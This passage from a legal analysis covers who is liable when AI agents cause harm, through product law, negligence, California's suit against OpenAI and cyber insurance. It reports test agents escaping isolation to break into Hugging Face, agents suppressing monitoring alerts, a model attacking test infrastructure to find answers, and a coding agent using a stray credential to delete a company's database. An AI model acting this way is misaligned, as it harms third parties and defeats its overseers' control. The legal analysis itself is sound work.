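The malfunction theory is useful only if the court treats the AI system as a product. Haykel (2025) reports in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that US courts have typically treated standalone software as a service, though this may be changing. A service provider is generally liable only for carelessness. Software inside a car is easier to classify because a car is plainly a product. According to Haykel, a jury in August 2025 found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, the first such verdict against a maker of autonomous vehicles.

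The leading chatbot decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, issued by a federal district court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her son, who had been talking to its chatbot characters, died by suicide. The company argued that the app was a service. Judge Anne Conway ruled that it was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. A product claim could therefore rest on a failure to check users' ages, but not on the content of a conversation alone.

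Earlier decisions had split on whether apps and social media platforms are products. In 2022, a Florida state court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product in a suit claiming that the app distracted a driver who then hit someone. In 2023, a California state court found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal court in the same state compared some features of social media platforms to physical goods.

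*Garcia* does not bind other courts, and the judge ruled at an early stage, when she had to accept the allegations as true. If other courts adopt its distinction, people harmed by AI agents should benefit more than people harmed by chatbots. Turning on a stove or deleting a database expresses no idea, so a complaint about either is more clearly about how the software works.

The decision also matters to developers whose models other companies build into their own products. Google remained a defendant in the case. One of the main questions in AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* is whether a developer like Google can be liable as the maker of a component. If so, a person harmed by a retailer's shopping agent might be able to sue both the retailer and the company that built the underlying model.

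### Purely financial loss

Even a plaintiff who can prove a defect or carelessness may recover nothing if the only loss was money. The economic loss rule, in its broad form, bars negligence claims for financial loss without physical injury or property damage. One reason for the rule is that a single accident can cost many people money. In a Pennsylvania case, a train derailment cut production at a factory, and its workers could not recover their lost wages from the railroad.

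States apply the rule differently. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that whether the rule applies depends on the source of the duty. If the defendant broke a promise in a contract, the plaintiff has to sue under the contract. If the duty exists independently of any contract, as UPMC's duty to protect its employees' data did, the plaintiff can recover purely financial losses. Business groups supporting UPMC told the court that most states apply the rule more broadly and bar such claims.

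In product liability, the economic loss rule usually makes it hard for businesses to recover purely financial losses. A retailer whose AI agent wipes its customer records has lost sales and staff time, but nobody is hurt and no physical property is damaged. The retailer could argue that the records were property and that the agent destroyed them. If the court disagreed, the retailer could probably claim only under its contract with the vendor, which may limit what the vendor has to pay.

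### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* resolves several of these questions in favor of injured people. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and EU countries must have national laws in place by December 9 of that year. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products.

Software is a product under Article 4, whether or not it comes inside a physical object. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's introduction says courts should treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

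A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts deciding this must consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements" and whether the product can keep learning after its release. A stove agent that any stranger can log into may therefore be defective even if it follows every command correctly.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the damage came from an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use, or if the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence as required. Where proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, the injured person may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

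"Malfunction" is therefore an even more costly word in Europe than in the United States, where a jury may infer a defect but does not have to. The directive also does not require the product to be lost or destroyed. (It would not have saved Coates, since claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market.)

Under Article 13, a third party's act, such as an attack, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage. There is no exception for crimes that nobody could have foreseen. If a hacker used the stove agent's weak password to start the fire, and the weak password made the agent defective, the company would have to pay the resident in full.

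The company can still mention the hacker, but to make a different argument. It would have to say that its security was as good as people were entitled to expect, so that the agent was not defective and the hacker was the only cause. A sophisticated attack that defeated good security might still leave the resident with no claim. The directive's other defenses are also narrow for software:

| The company's defense | How the directive treats it |
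|---|---|
| "We never put the product on the market or into service." | A full defense if the company proves it |
| "The defect appeared later." | Fails if the defect came from software, or from a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control |
| "Nobody could have discovered the defect." | Works only if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made discovery impossible; countries may restrict this defense |
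| "The injured person was careless." | Can reduce or remove liability |
| "Our contract excludes liability." | Has no effect against the injured person |

The defense that a defect was undiscoverable will probably matter most after an attack through a previously unknown flaw. The company would have to show that experts could not have found the flaw with the methods available while the product was under its control. Showing that no one had found it would not be enough.

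The directive excludes much of the harm AI agents are likely to cause. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim for their own losses, although an insurer that has compensated someone can take over that person's claim. The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data, excluding property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes.

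A family whose AI agent wipes its photo library could therefore claim the cost of recovering the photos, but a retailer whose agent wipes its customer records could not. A thief who only copies the family's photos does not destroy or corrupt them, so the family would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR, which the directive leaves in place.

### A model that nobody had sold

All of these rules are hard to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. BTO's *When AI goes rogue* lists several parties whose conduct a court might examine after such an incident, including the system's developer, tester and host. OpenAI was both developer and tester. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of dealing with the break-in.

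A US product claim would probably fail at the outset. Under the Restatement, a company is liable for harm caused by a product that was defective when the company sold or otherwise distributed it. OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the unreleased model. It did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining agents, but the tested version had weaker safeguards than the one on sale, so Hugging Face would struggle to show that a defect in the version on sale had caused the intrusion.

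The EU directive reaches further in principle. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and "putting into service" covers the first commercial use in the EU of a product that nobody has marketed. A developer that tested an unreleased model in Europe might therefore be liable, although it could argue that a test is not yet commercial use. The directive would not help Hugging Face, because the intrusion happened months before the new rules apply and companies cannot claim under them. Its customers could not claim merely because an agent had copied their data.

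That leaves negligence, which does not require a sale. Hugging Face would rely on *Dittman* and *Sonic* to argue that OpenAI created the risk by testing the hacking ability of models with reduced safeguards, and so owed reasonable care to anyone the models might attack. It would point to the warning signs OpenAI staff had seen in May and June, and the monitoring software OpenAI had not used.

OpenAI could reply that nobody could have foreseen hundreds of supposedly isolated agents organizing an attack through an improvised message board. The harm was easy to foresee if it is described more broadly, as a model attacking someone outside the test. OpenAI isolated the test because a model with hacking skills might do that.

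Hugging Face could also invoke *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself, since OpenAI controlled the agents and the test environment. Keeping the model in-house would strengthen that inference, even though it would defeat a product claim. OpenAI would answer that the agents escaped through an unknown flaw in another company's software, which can happen to a careful developer. Hugging Face might not need the inference, because so much evidence is now public.

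Calling the incident an attack would give OpenAI little protection. No outside criminal set the agents to work, and an AI model is not a "person" whose crime could be a superseding cause. California law also bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could point to Hugging Face's failure to wake anyone when its monitoring detected the attack, but in most states that would reduce the damages rather than remove liability. OpenAI's defense would be far stronger if a stranger had broken into the test and directed the agents at Hugging Face.

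The label could also affect Hugging Face as a defendant. If its customers sued it for poor security, its first account of the incident would have supported a superseding-cause defense blaming an unknown criminal. OpenAI's announcement on July 21 weakened that defense, because the California instruction requires an intentional or criminal act and no person had intended the break-in. Hugging Face could still blame OpenAI's carelessness, but it would have to explain why it could not reasonably have foreseen this break-in, given that it expects intruders.

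Hugging Face's greatest difficulty in suing OpenAI might be the kind of loss it suffered, which was probably the cost of investigation, repairs and staff time. Under Pennsylvania's approach, it could recover these costs because the duty to keep hacking software under control does not come from a contract. In a state with a stricter rule, it would have to show property damage, perhaps by arguing that it had to rebuild the systems the agents had entered. If that failed, it could bring a contract claim, since OpenAI was its customer and may have broken Hugging Face's terms of service.

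## "The AI acted on its own" as a defence

No outside hacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI cannot blame one. A company in that position might be tempted to blame the model instead. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. No person chose the harmful act.
2. No person could have foreseen it.
3. People are liable only for harm that they chose or could have foreseen.
4. Therefore no one is liable.

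The conclusion follows if the premises are true. OpenAI's public statements about the intrusion do not draw this conclusion, and the company has acknowledged since July 21 that the models were its own. But this argument is the obvious legal use of the label "autonomous model action", and some of its premises are harder to rebut than others.

### Whether anyone chose the act

Often, no person chose the last step before the harm. METR found that nobody told any agent to attack Hugging Face. According to KQED, the models were told to hack but "were not told to leave the building".

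In a negligence claim, though, the last step usually matters less than the decisions people made before it. A driver who parks on a hill without setting the brake has to pay for the shop window the car rolls into, even though nobody chose for it to roll. OpenAI's staff chose to test hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and they let the tests continue after the security alert of June 27.

A developer could fairly reply that this argument would apply to any harm an AI agent does, since all such harm can be traced to somebody's decision to build or use the agent. Building an agent is not careless in itself, so the plaintiff has to identify a particular careless decision and show that it led to the harm.

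A defendant can also use the premise to argue that the AI made the choice and should answer for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar argument. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's real policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

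Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

*Moffatt* is famous but weak authority. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, even in British Columbia. Rivers held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so liability was not automatic. The chatbot was also doing its job, though badly, when it misstated a fare policy, unlike an agent that goes outside its job by breaking into a stranger's servers. The case is still useful against a company that argues its software is a separate party.

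### California's ban on the defense

California has ruled out this defence by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. If a plaintiff alleges that an AI harmed them and sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" it, the defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The ban therefore covers a retailer that uses an AI agent as well as the company that built the model.

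The ban is narrow, because a defendant can still use any other defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, or about another person's fault. Suppose the company that sold the stove-controlling agent is defending itself in California:

| What the company says | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| "The agent decided by itself to turn on the stove, so we are not responsible." | Barred |
| "The agent's decision was a new cause that relieves us of liability." | Probably barred, as the same claim in other words |
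| "In two years of testing, no agent ever turned on an unattended stove." | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "A short circuit lit the stove, not the agent's command." | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| "An installer had switched off the confirmation step." | Allowed, as evidence of another person's fault |

AB 316 thus bars defendants from arguing that no person chose what the AI did, but still lets them argue that no person could have foreseen it. Defense lawyers will probably try to recast the first argument as the second. They can't use evidence that the model surprised its developer to blame the model, but they can use it to argue that any careful developer would have been surprised. A judge may have to tell a jury to consider the evidence only for the permitted purpose.

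The act gives plaintiffs no new claim and doesn't change what they have to prove. It may change few results, since no AI system is a legal person who could take the blame. Its clearest effect is on superseding cause, where a defendant might otherwise have compared its AI agent's decision to a stranger's crime. No published ruling applying the section had been found by early December 2026, so the line between barred and permitted arguments is untested.

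### Liability without choice or foresight

Civil liability does not always require choice or foresight. An employer must pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired them carefully and forbade what they did. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor came back drunk to his ship, which was in a floating dry dock, and turned some wheels on the dock wall. The wheels controlled valves that let water into the dock's tanks. The tanks flooded, and the ship and part of the dock sank.

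Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable even though nobody had reason to expect the sailor's act. It was enough that sailors coming and going might damage the dock in some way. By the same reasoning, a company that runs hacking tests should pay when the hacking reaches a third party, even if it does so in a way nobody expected.

Lawyers have suggested extending employer liability to AI agents, but the doctrine is hard to apply to software. An employer is liable for a wrong that its employee committed, and software cannot commit a wrong because it owes nobody a legal duty. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), which covers people who act for others, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and not as agents. On that view, a program that does something unexpected is like any other tool that goes wrong, and the plaintiff has to rely on negligence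 or product liability.

Courts would also find it hard to decide what counts as an AI agent's work. Employers generally are not liable for what employees do entirely for their own purposes. OpenAI could argue that its agents had abandoned their task when they attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face could answer that the agents were still trying to score well on OpenAI's test, much as a salesperson who lies to customers to meet a target is still working for the company. If one company builds an agent and another uses it, a court would also have to decide which was the employer.

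Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would avoid these difficulties by applying an older rule. People who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, generally pay for the resulting harm no matter how careful they were. He would include advanced AI because, he argues, it poses some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

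The Hugging Face intrusion is an awkward example for this proposal. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts ask if reasonable care would make it safe, and OpenAI's account of the monitoring it could have used suggests that more care would have helped a lot. A plaintiff can argue both that OpenAI was careless and that no amount of care would have been enough, but evidence for either claim undermines the other. The rule also normally requires the activity to be uncommon, which is easier to say of testing an unreleased model's hacking ability than of using AI in general.

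### Computer crime, where intent matters

The autonomy argument is much stronger in criminal law, because hacking offenses require a guilty state of mind. The central offense in the main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is to "intentionally" access a computer without authorization, or beyond one's authorization, and obtain information. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude people who got into a computer by mistake or through carelessness.

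Some CFAA offenses punish reckless or accidental damage, but only if the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. Another punishes intentionally causing damage by sending a program or command. A developer whose agent escapes from a test has usually intended neither the access nor the damage.

A program's independence is no defense if the person who released it wanted it to break in. In 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the early internet. It spread much faster than he had planned and crashed computers across the United States. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access, but not that he intended the damage. Although the worm found its own targets, Morris had built it to enter computers he had no permission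 to use.

OpenAI's case is different because the company wanted its agents to break into a target program inside the test and tried to confine them to the test. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but prosecutors could not use this to prove OpenAI's intent, because the CFAA punishes people and organizations, and an organization's intent has to come from the people who work for it.

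The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to a similar result. Under section 1, a person commits an offense by making a computer do something, intending to gain access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorized. They don't need to have a particular computer in mind, so someone who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find is guilty even if they never learn who the victims were. Section 3 covers acts that impair a computer. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorized.

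Cases between an escaped test and a deliberate attack are harder. If someone tells an agent to get a competitor's price list "by any means", prosecutors would have to prove that the person meant to include hacking. If an engineer discovers that an agent has got into a stranger's server and lets it carry on, the engineer could be guilty from that point, even though the original break-in was an accident.

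This makes the warning signs of May and June important for OpenAI. California alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. Whether it ignored or missed them matters little in a negligence case but could matter a great deal in a criminal one, because someone who ignored a sign may have known that the agents were inside other people's computers, while someone who missed it did not.

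The same intent requirement limits victims' civil claims. The CFAA lets anyone who suffers loss from a violation sue, but to show a violation, Hugging Face would have to prove that someone at OpenAI intended the access. The act also rules out claims for negligent software design. The law on cyberattacks may therefore be the least useful one for Hugging Face to sue under, even if "cyberattack" accurately describes what happened to it.

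### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided this problem by suing OpenAI under civil statutes. He filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, against the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's rights that a court can order someone to stop.

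Bonta rejects the autonomy argument. According to the complaint, talk of the intrusion has evoked "science fiction fantasies", but the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. At a press conference, he said he would not let anyone "pass off the blame to machines" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The complaint calls the intrusion "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", whereas OpenAI had written of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

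But Bonta does not deny that the agents acted autonomously, and his case partly depends on it. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish their tasks. He can call the models unpredictable and their attack predictable if the two words apply to different things, although OpenAI might call this a contradiction. For example, a tiger's keeper cannot predict whom it will bite or when, but can predict that it may bite someone if it gets out.

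The allegations about OpenAI's own conduct are more detailed. Bonta says the company deliberately removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models, and that it missed or ignored the warnings in the weeks before the attack. He also says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI says its own alert of July 19 also helped it find out. Bonta attributes these failures to a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

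Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. He says it broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The argument that the AI acted on its own has no bearing on this claim, because people at OpenAI wrote the assurances. California courts ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, not whether the company meant to deceive. OpenAI could still argue that its statements were accurate when it made them, or too general for anyone to rely on.

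In his announcement, quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Readers could take this to mean 80 hacks, but the complaint is more specific. It alleges that OpenAI admitted it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", which could include an agent that reached the internet briefly and harmed nobody. The complaint does describe some serious cases, such as attacks on a foreign government's health databases and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Incidents before July help show that OpenAI should have expected the attack, while later ones can only show that the danger continues.

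Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) presents this accusation and the danger to state and private computer systems as the main points of the suit. If the accusation is true, nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how serious most of the 80 incidents were.

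Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that he also wants lost money returned to people and organizations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant. The state could seek far more by counting each person who saw a misleading statement, but an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than either sum.

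In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office presents the suit as a question of who should pay. It argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

AB 316 may matter less to this case than its subject suggests. It covers suits over harm "to the plaintiff", but the plaintiff here is the people of California, and most of the known damage was to Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore argue that the law's ban on the autonomy defence does not apply. Winning that point would help OpenAI little, since a judge could still reject the defence on grounds that predate the law.

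Other plaintiffs and officials treat the AI's autonomy as part of the accusation. On November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which models "acted without human intervention", including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike Bonta, these groups must show that they lost money or property themselves, because the law requires this of private plaintiffs.

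In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over its "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a group of states had already demanded that the company stop the kind of testing that led to the hack.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded to the California suit by saying it had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity". Its statement, which Smalley quotes, lists a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organizations, stronger safeguards and a framework for disclosing misalignment. OpenAI also said the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

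The phrase "misaligned model activity" places the cause in the model, as "rogue" does, but OpenAI did not say that this excuses the company. Its reply is better understood as a claim that it behaved responsibly given a problem nobody has solved. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after being served, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December 2026.

OpenAI has some good arguments. It isolated the tests, and the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. The attack did limited damage, and OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards, so it can argue that there is no continuing nuisance for a court to stop. California's nuisance precedents also mostly concern more tangible dangers. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), for example, an appeals court upheld liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was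 dangerous. Bonta's repeated use of "knowingly" looks like an attempt to fit OpenAI into that pattern, but the lead paint in *ConAgra* was already on the walls of people's houses.

The point about other labs is weaker as a legal defense. Common industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owner of two tugboats was liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs had none either. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. OpenAI's unused monitoring software was arguably such a precaution.

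### Disclosures as evidence of foreseeability

What a developer publishes about its models' autonomous behavior can later help a plaintiff prove that the developer should have expected similar behavior. Bonta uses OpenAI's statements this way, pointing out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. That makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that it didn't foresee the danger.

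Those old warnings are only moderate evidence because they were general. A company that warns of AI-powered cyberattacks may mean attacks by criminals using its models, not by its own test agents. The observations of May and June 2026 are much better evidence because they concerned the same kind of agents escaping from the same kind of test. The public knows about them largely because OpenAI put them in the technical report it had promised state officials.

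Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October admission that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding, a month later, that more capable models are harder to supervise. These later disclosures cannot show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July, but they are evidence of a continuing risk, which Bonta needs to justify a court order. If OpenAI's agents attack someone else in 2027, the same documents will be evidence that the attack was foreseeable.

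Under California's rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless before it. OpenAI's new safeguards should therefore not count as proof that it was negligent in July. But the rule does not protect evidence of what the company already knew, and a court can order it to hand over unpublished internal records. A developer that did not disclose earlier escapes would leave less public evidence against itself, but would look worse if the records came out.

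Past incidents can also be used as evidence against other developers. Porcaro mentions a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute about a model that tried to break into the institute's test infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible problem. Because that report, the Hugging Face intrusion and the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta are all public, a developer whose agent escapes from a hacking test in 2027 will struggle to convince a court that nobody could have foreseen it. A plaintiff could also quote OpenAI's statement that every major lab has identified the problem.

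## Which insurance policy pays

Whoever bears the loss from an AI incident will usually try to recover some of it from an insurer. Whether the insurer pays, and how much, depends on the wording of the policy, and many policies have different triggers and caps for attacks and accidents. A business may also hold several policies, and one incident can fall under more than one of them.

| Policy | What it normally covers | An AI loss it might reach |
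|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The company's own costs after a computer incident, and some claims against it | A hacker tricks a retailer's AI agent into sending out customer records |
| Professional liability, or errors and omissions (E&O) | Clients' claims that a service or software failed them | A vendor's agent deletes a client's orders |
| General liability | Outsiders' claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as libel | The stove-controlling agent starts a fire |
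| Directors' and officers' liability (D&O) | Claims over what a company's leaders did or said | Executives exaggerate what the company's AI can do, and shareholders sue |
| AI-specific | Failures of an AI model | A model performs worse than its seller promised |

Cyber insurance applies to the most AI incidents because it pays for a company's own losses as well as claims against it. CFC's *Cyber Proactive Response* (2025), for example, covers legal advice, notification letters and regulatory defense after a data breach. Professional liability insurance matters most to companies that sell software. The law firm Fenwick explains that these policies could cover AI errors without mentioning AI because they already covered software failures. As an example of directors' liability, the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes a company that overstates its AI capabilities.

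AI-specific policies cover less than their name suggests. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell such policies, which mainly cover underperforming models, false outputs and intellectual property infringement, according to the Reuters report *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026). An agent that breaks into a stranger's network does not obviously fit any of these categories.

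The policies also leave gaps between them. Ordinary property insurance usually pays for lost income only after physical damage, as an executive of the insurer Intact told analysts, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Why CrowdStrike insured losses weren't as big as expected*. Cyber insurers often exclude physical harm, as the British insurer Beazley (2021) does in its policy form for a company's own losses. The maker of the stove agent would therefore claim under its general liability policy after a fire, whether the agent malfunctioned or a hacker sent the command.

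### Security failure and system failure

Under the 2021 form, Beazley pays for income lost through a "security breach" or a "system failure". A security breach, which many insurers call a security failure, is a failure of computer security to prevent unauthorized access or use, malicious code, or an attack that floods a system with traffic. A system failure is "an unintentional and unplanned interruption of computer systems", but Beazley excludes any interruption that results from a security breach.

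These triggers roughly match the labels "cyberattack" and "malfunction". Human error usually falls under system failure, since an engineer who shuts down the wrong server has caused an unplanned interruption. An autonomous model action has no trigger of its own.

Some policies cover interruptions caused by security failures but not those caused by other system failures. ePerils (2016) reproduces an older form under which the insurer pays for network interruption "solely as a result of a Security Failure". Under *Cyber Insurance*, a policy published by the city of Franklin, Indiana, the insurer pays for lost income only if a security compromise was the sole and direct cause of the disruption. The city would receive nothing if a bad software update caused the same disruption. By contrast, a Corvus Insurance form for technology companies lists system failure as a separate trigger for coverage.

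The cause named for an incident can affect coverage for one kind of cost but not another. Beazley's 2021 form covers restoring lost data after either a security breach or a fault. A different form, set out in Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance*, covers lost income after either event but data recovery only after a security breach. Under that form, a company that loses its records through a fault could claim for lost sales but not for the cost of recovering the records.

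Insurers rarely pay a covered loss in full. The company bears the first part, called the retention, and coverage for lost income normally also has a **waiting period**, a deductible measured in hours. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, says the waiting period is usually 8 to 12 hours but can range from 6 to 24. BCS Insurance Company set it at 10 hours in a Kentucky policy.

A waiting period applies to both attacks and accidents, but it probably excludes more accidents from cover. The average ransomware event lasts 25 days, according to figures from the broker Willis in Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). By contrast, engineers who can reverse a faulty update may have the systems running again before cover begins.

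A **sublimit** is a lower cap on one kind of loss within the policy's overall limit. For example, a $5 million policy may cover only $1 million in losses from system failures. Sublimits are easy to miss because people remember the overall limit.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest test of system-failure wording so far began on July 19, 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world. Although no one had attacked them, airlines, banks and hospitals lost systems they depended on, much as they would have in a major attack.

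Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the outage's direct cost to the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss was $44 million per company and $143 million per airline. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, expected cyber policies to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube estimated that all stand-alone cyber policies worldwide would cover $400 million to $1.5 billion. Both companies published within days of the outage, so these figures are early estimates, not counts of claims paid.

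The cause explains only part of the shortfall. Parametrix blamed large retentions and low policy limits, which would also have reduced payments after an attack. CyberCube did cite the cause, saying that claims would probably depend on cover for system failures at suppliers, which many policies lacked and others capped with a sublimit. According to Claims Journal (2024), the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected the absence of malice to limit cover, and added that the outage had been fairly short.

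Companies also had to work out whose system had failed. IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, argues that because CrowdStrike was an outside vendor, its customers probably needed "contingent" business interruption cover, which pays for outages at a supplier. That is less clear under Beazley's wording, which counts the software on a company's own computers as part of the company's systems. An airline whose computers crashed could have claimed for a failure of its own system under that wording. A hotel that lost bookings because the airline was down would have needed some other cover.

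Suing CrowdStrike was a difficult alternative to an insurance claim because its standard contract capped its liability to a customer at the fees for the product and excluded lost profits. When Delta Air Lines demanded more than $500 million, CrowdStrike replied that its liability was in the "single-digit millions".

A year after the CrowdStrike outage, people in the industry described its financial effect on insurers as negligible, according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*. If the early estimates were roughly right, the affected companies bore most of the loss themselves.

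### Merck and the label "act of war"

Insurers and policyholders had already disputed a label in a much larger single claim. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian company's accounting software to computers around the world. It disabled about 40,000 machines at the drug company Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Merck had $1.75 billion of property insurance that covered damage to data and software.

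The US government attributed NotPetya to the Russian military. Merck's insurers then refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Both sides agreed on what had happened to Merck's computers but disagreed on how to describe the cause. If a court accepted the insurers' description, Merck would get nothing.

Merck won in a New Jersey trial court in 2021 and again on appeal in 2023, in *Merck & Co. v. ACE American Insurance Co.* The appeals court held that the war exclusion required at least some military action, so it did not apply to a cyberattack that reached a civilian company through accounting software. By then, some insurers had settled, and about $700 million was still in dispute. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

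The burden of proof helped Merck. In US insurance law, the policyholder generally has to show that a loss falls within the policy's coverage, but the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies, and courts interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them. A company whose AI agent deletes its data could be in a weaker position than Merck, because it may first have to prove that a security failure or system failure occurred.

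Insurers responded by rewriting their war exclusions. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks, and IRMI reports that most cyber insurers have tightened their exclusions. If a foreign military used AI agents to shut down a power company, the company's insurer might now have a stronger case for denying the claim than Merck's insurers did.

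### PocketOS and the missing intruder

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane says the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

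By Crane's account, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using another credential it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings.

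When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but Railway confirms the main facts. Abdelwahab writes for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the credential was valid and that the system carried out the command as it would have for anyone. He adds that Railway has since recovered all the data.

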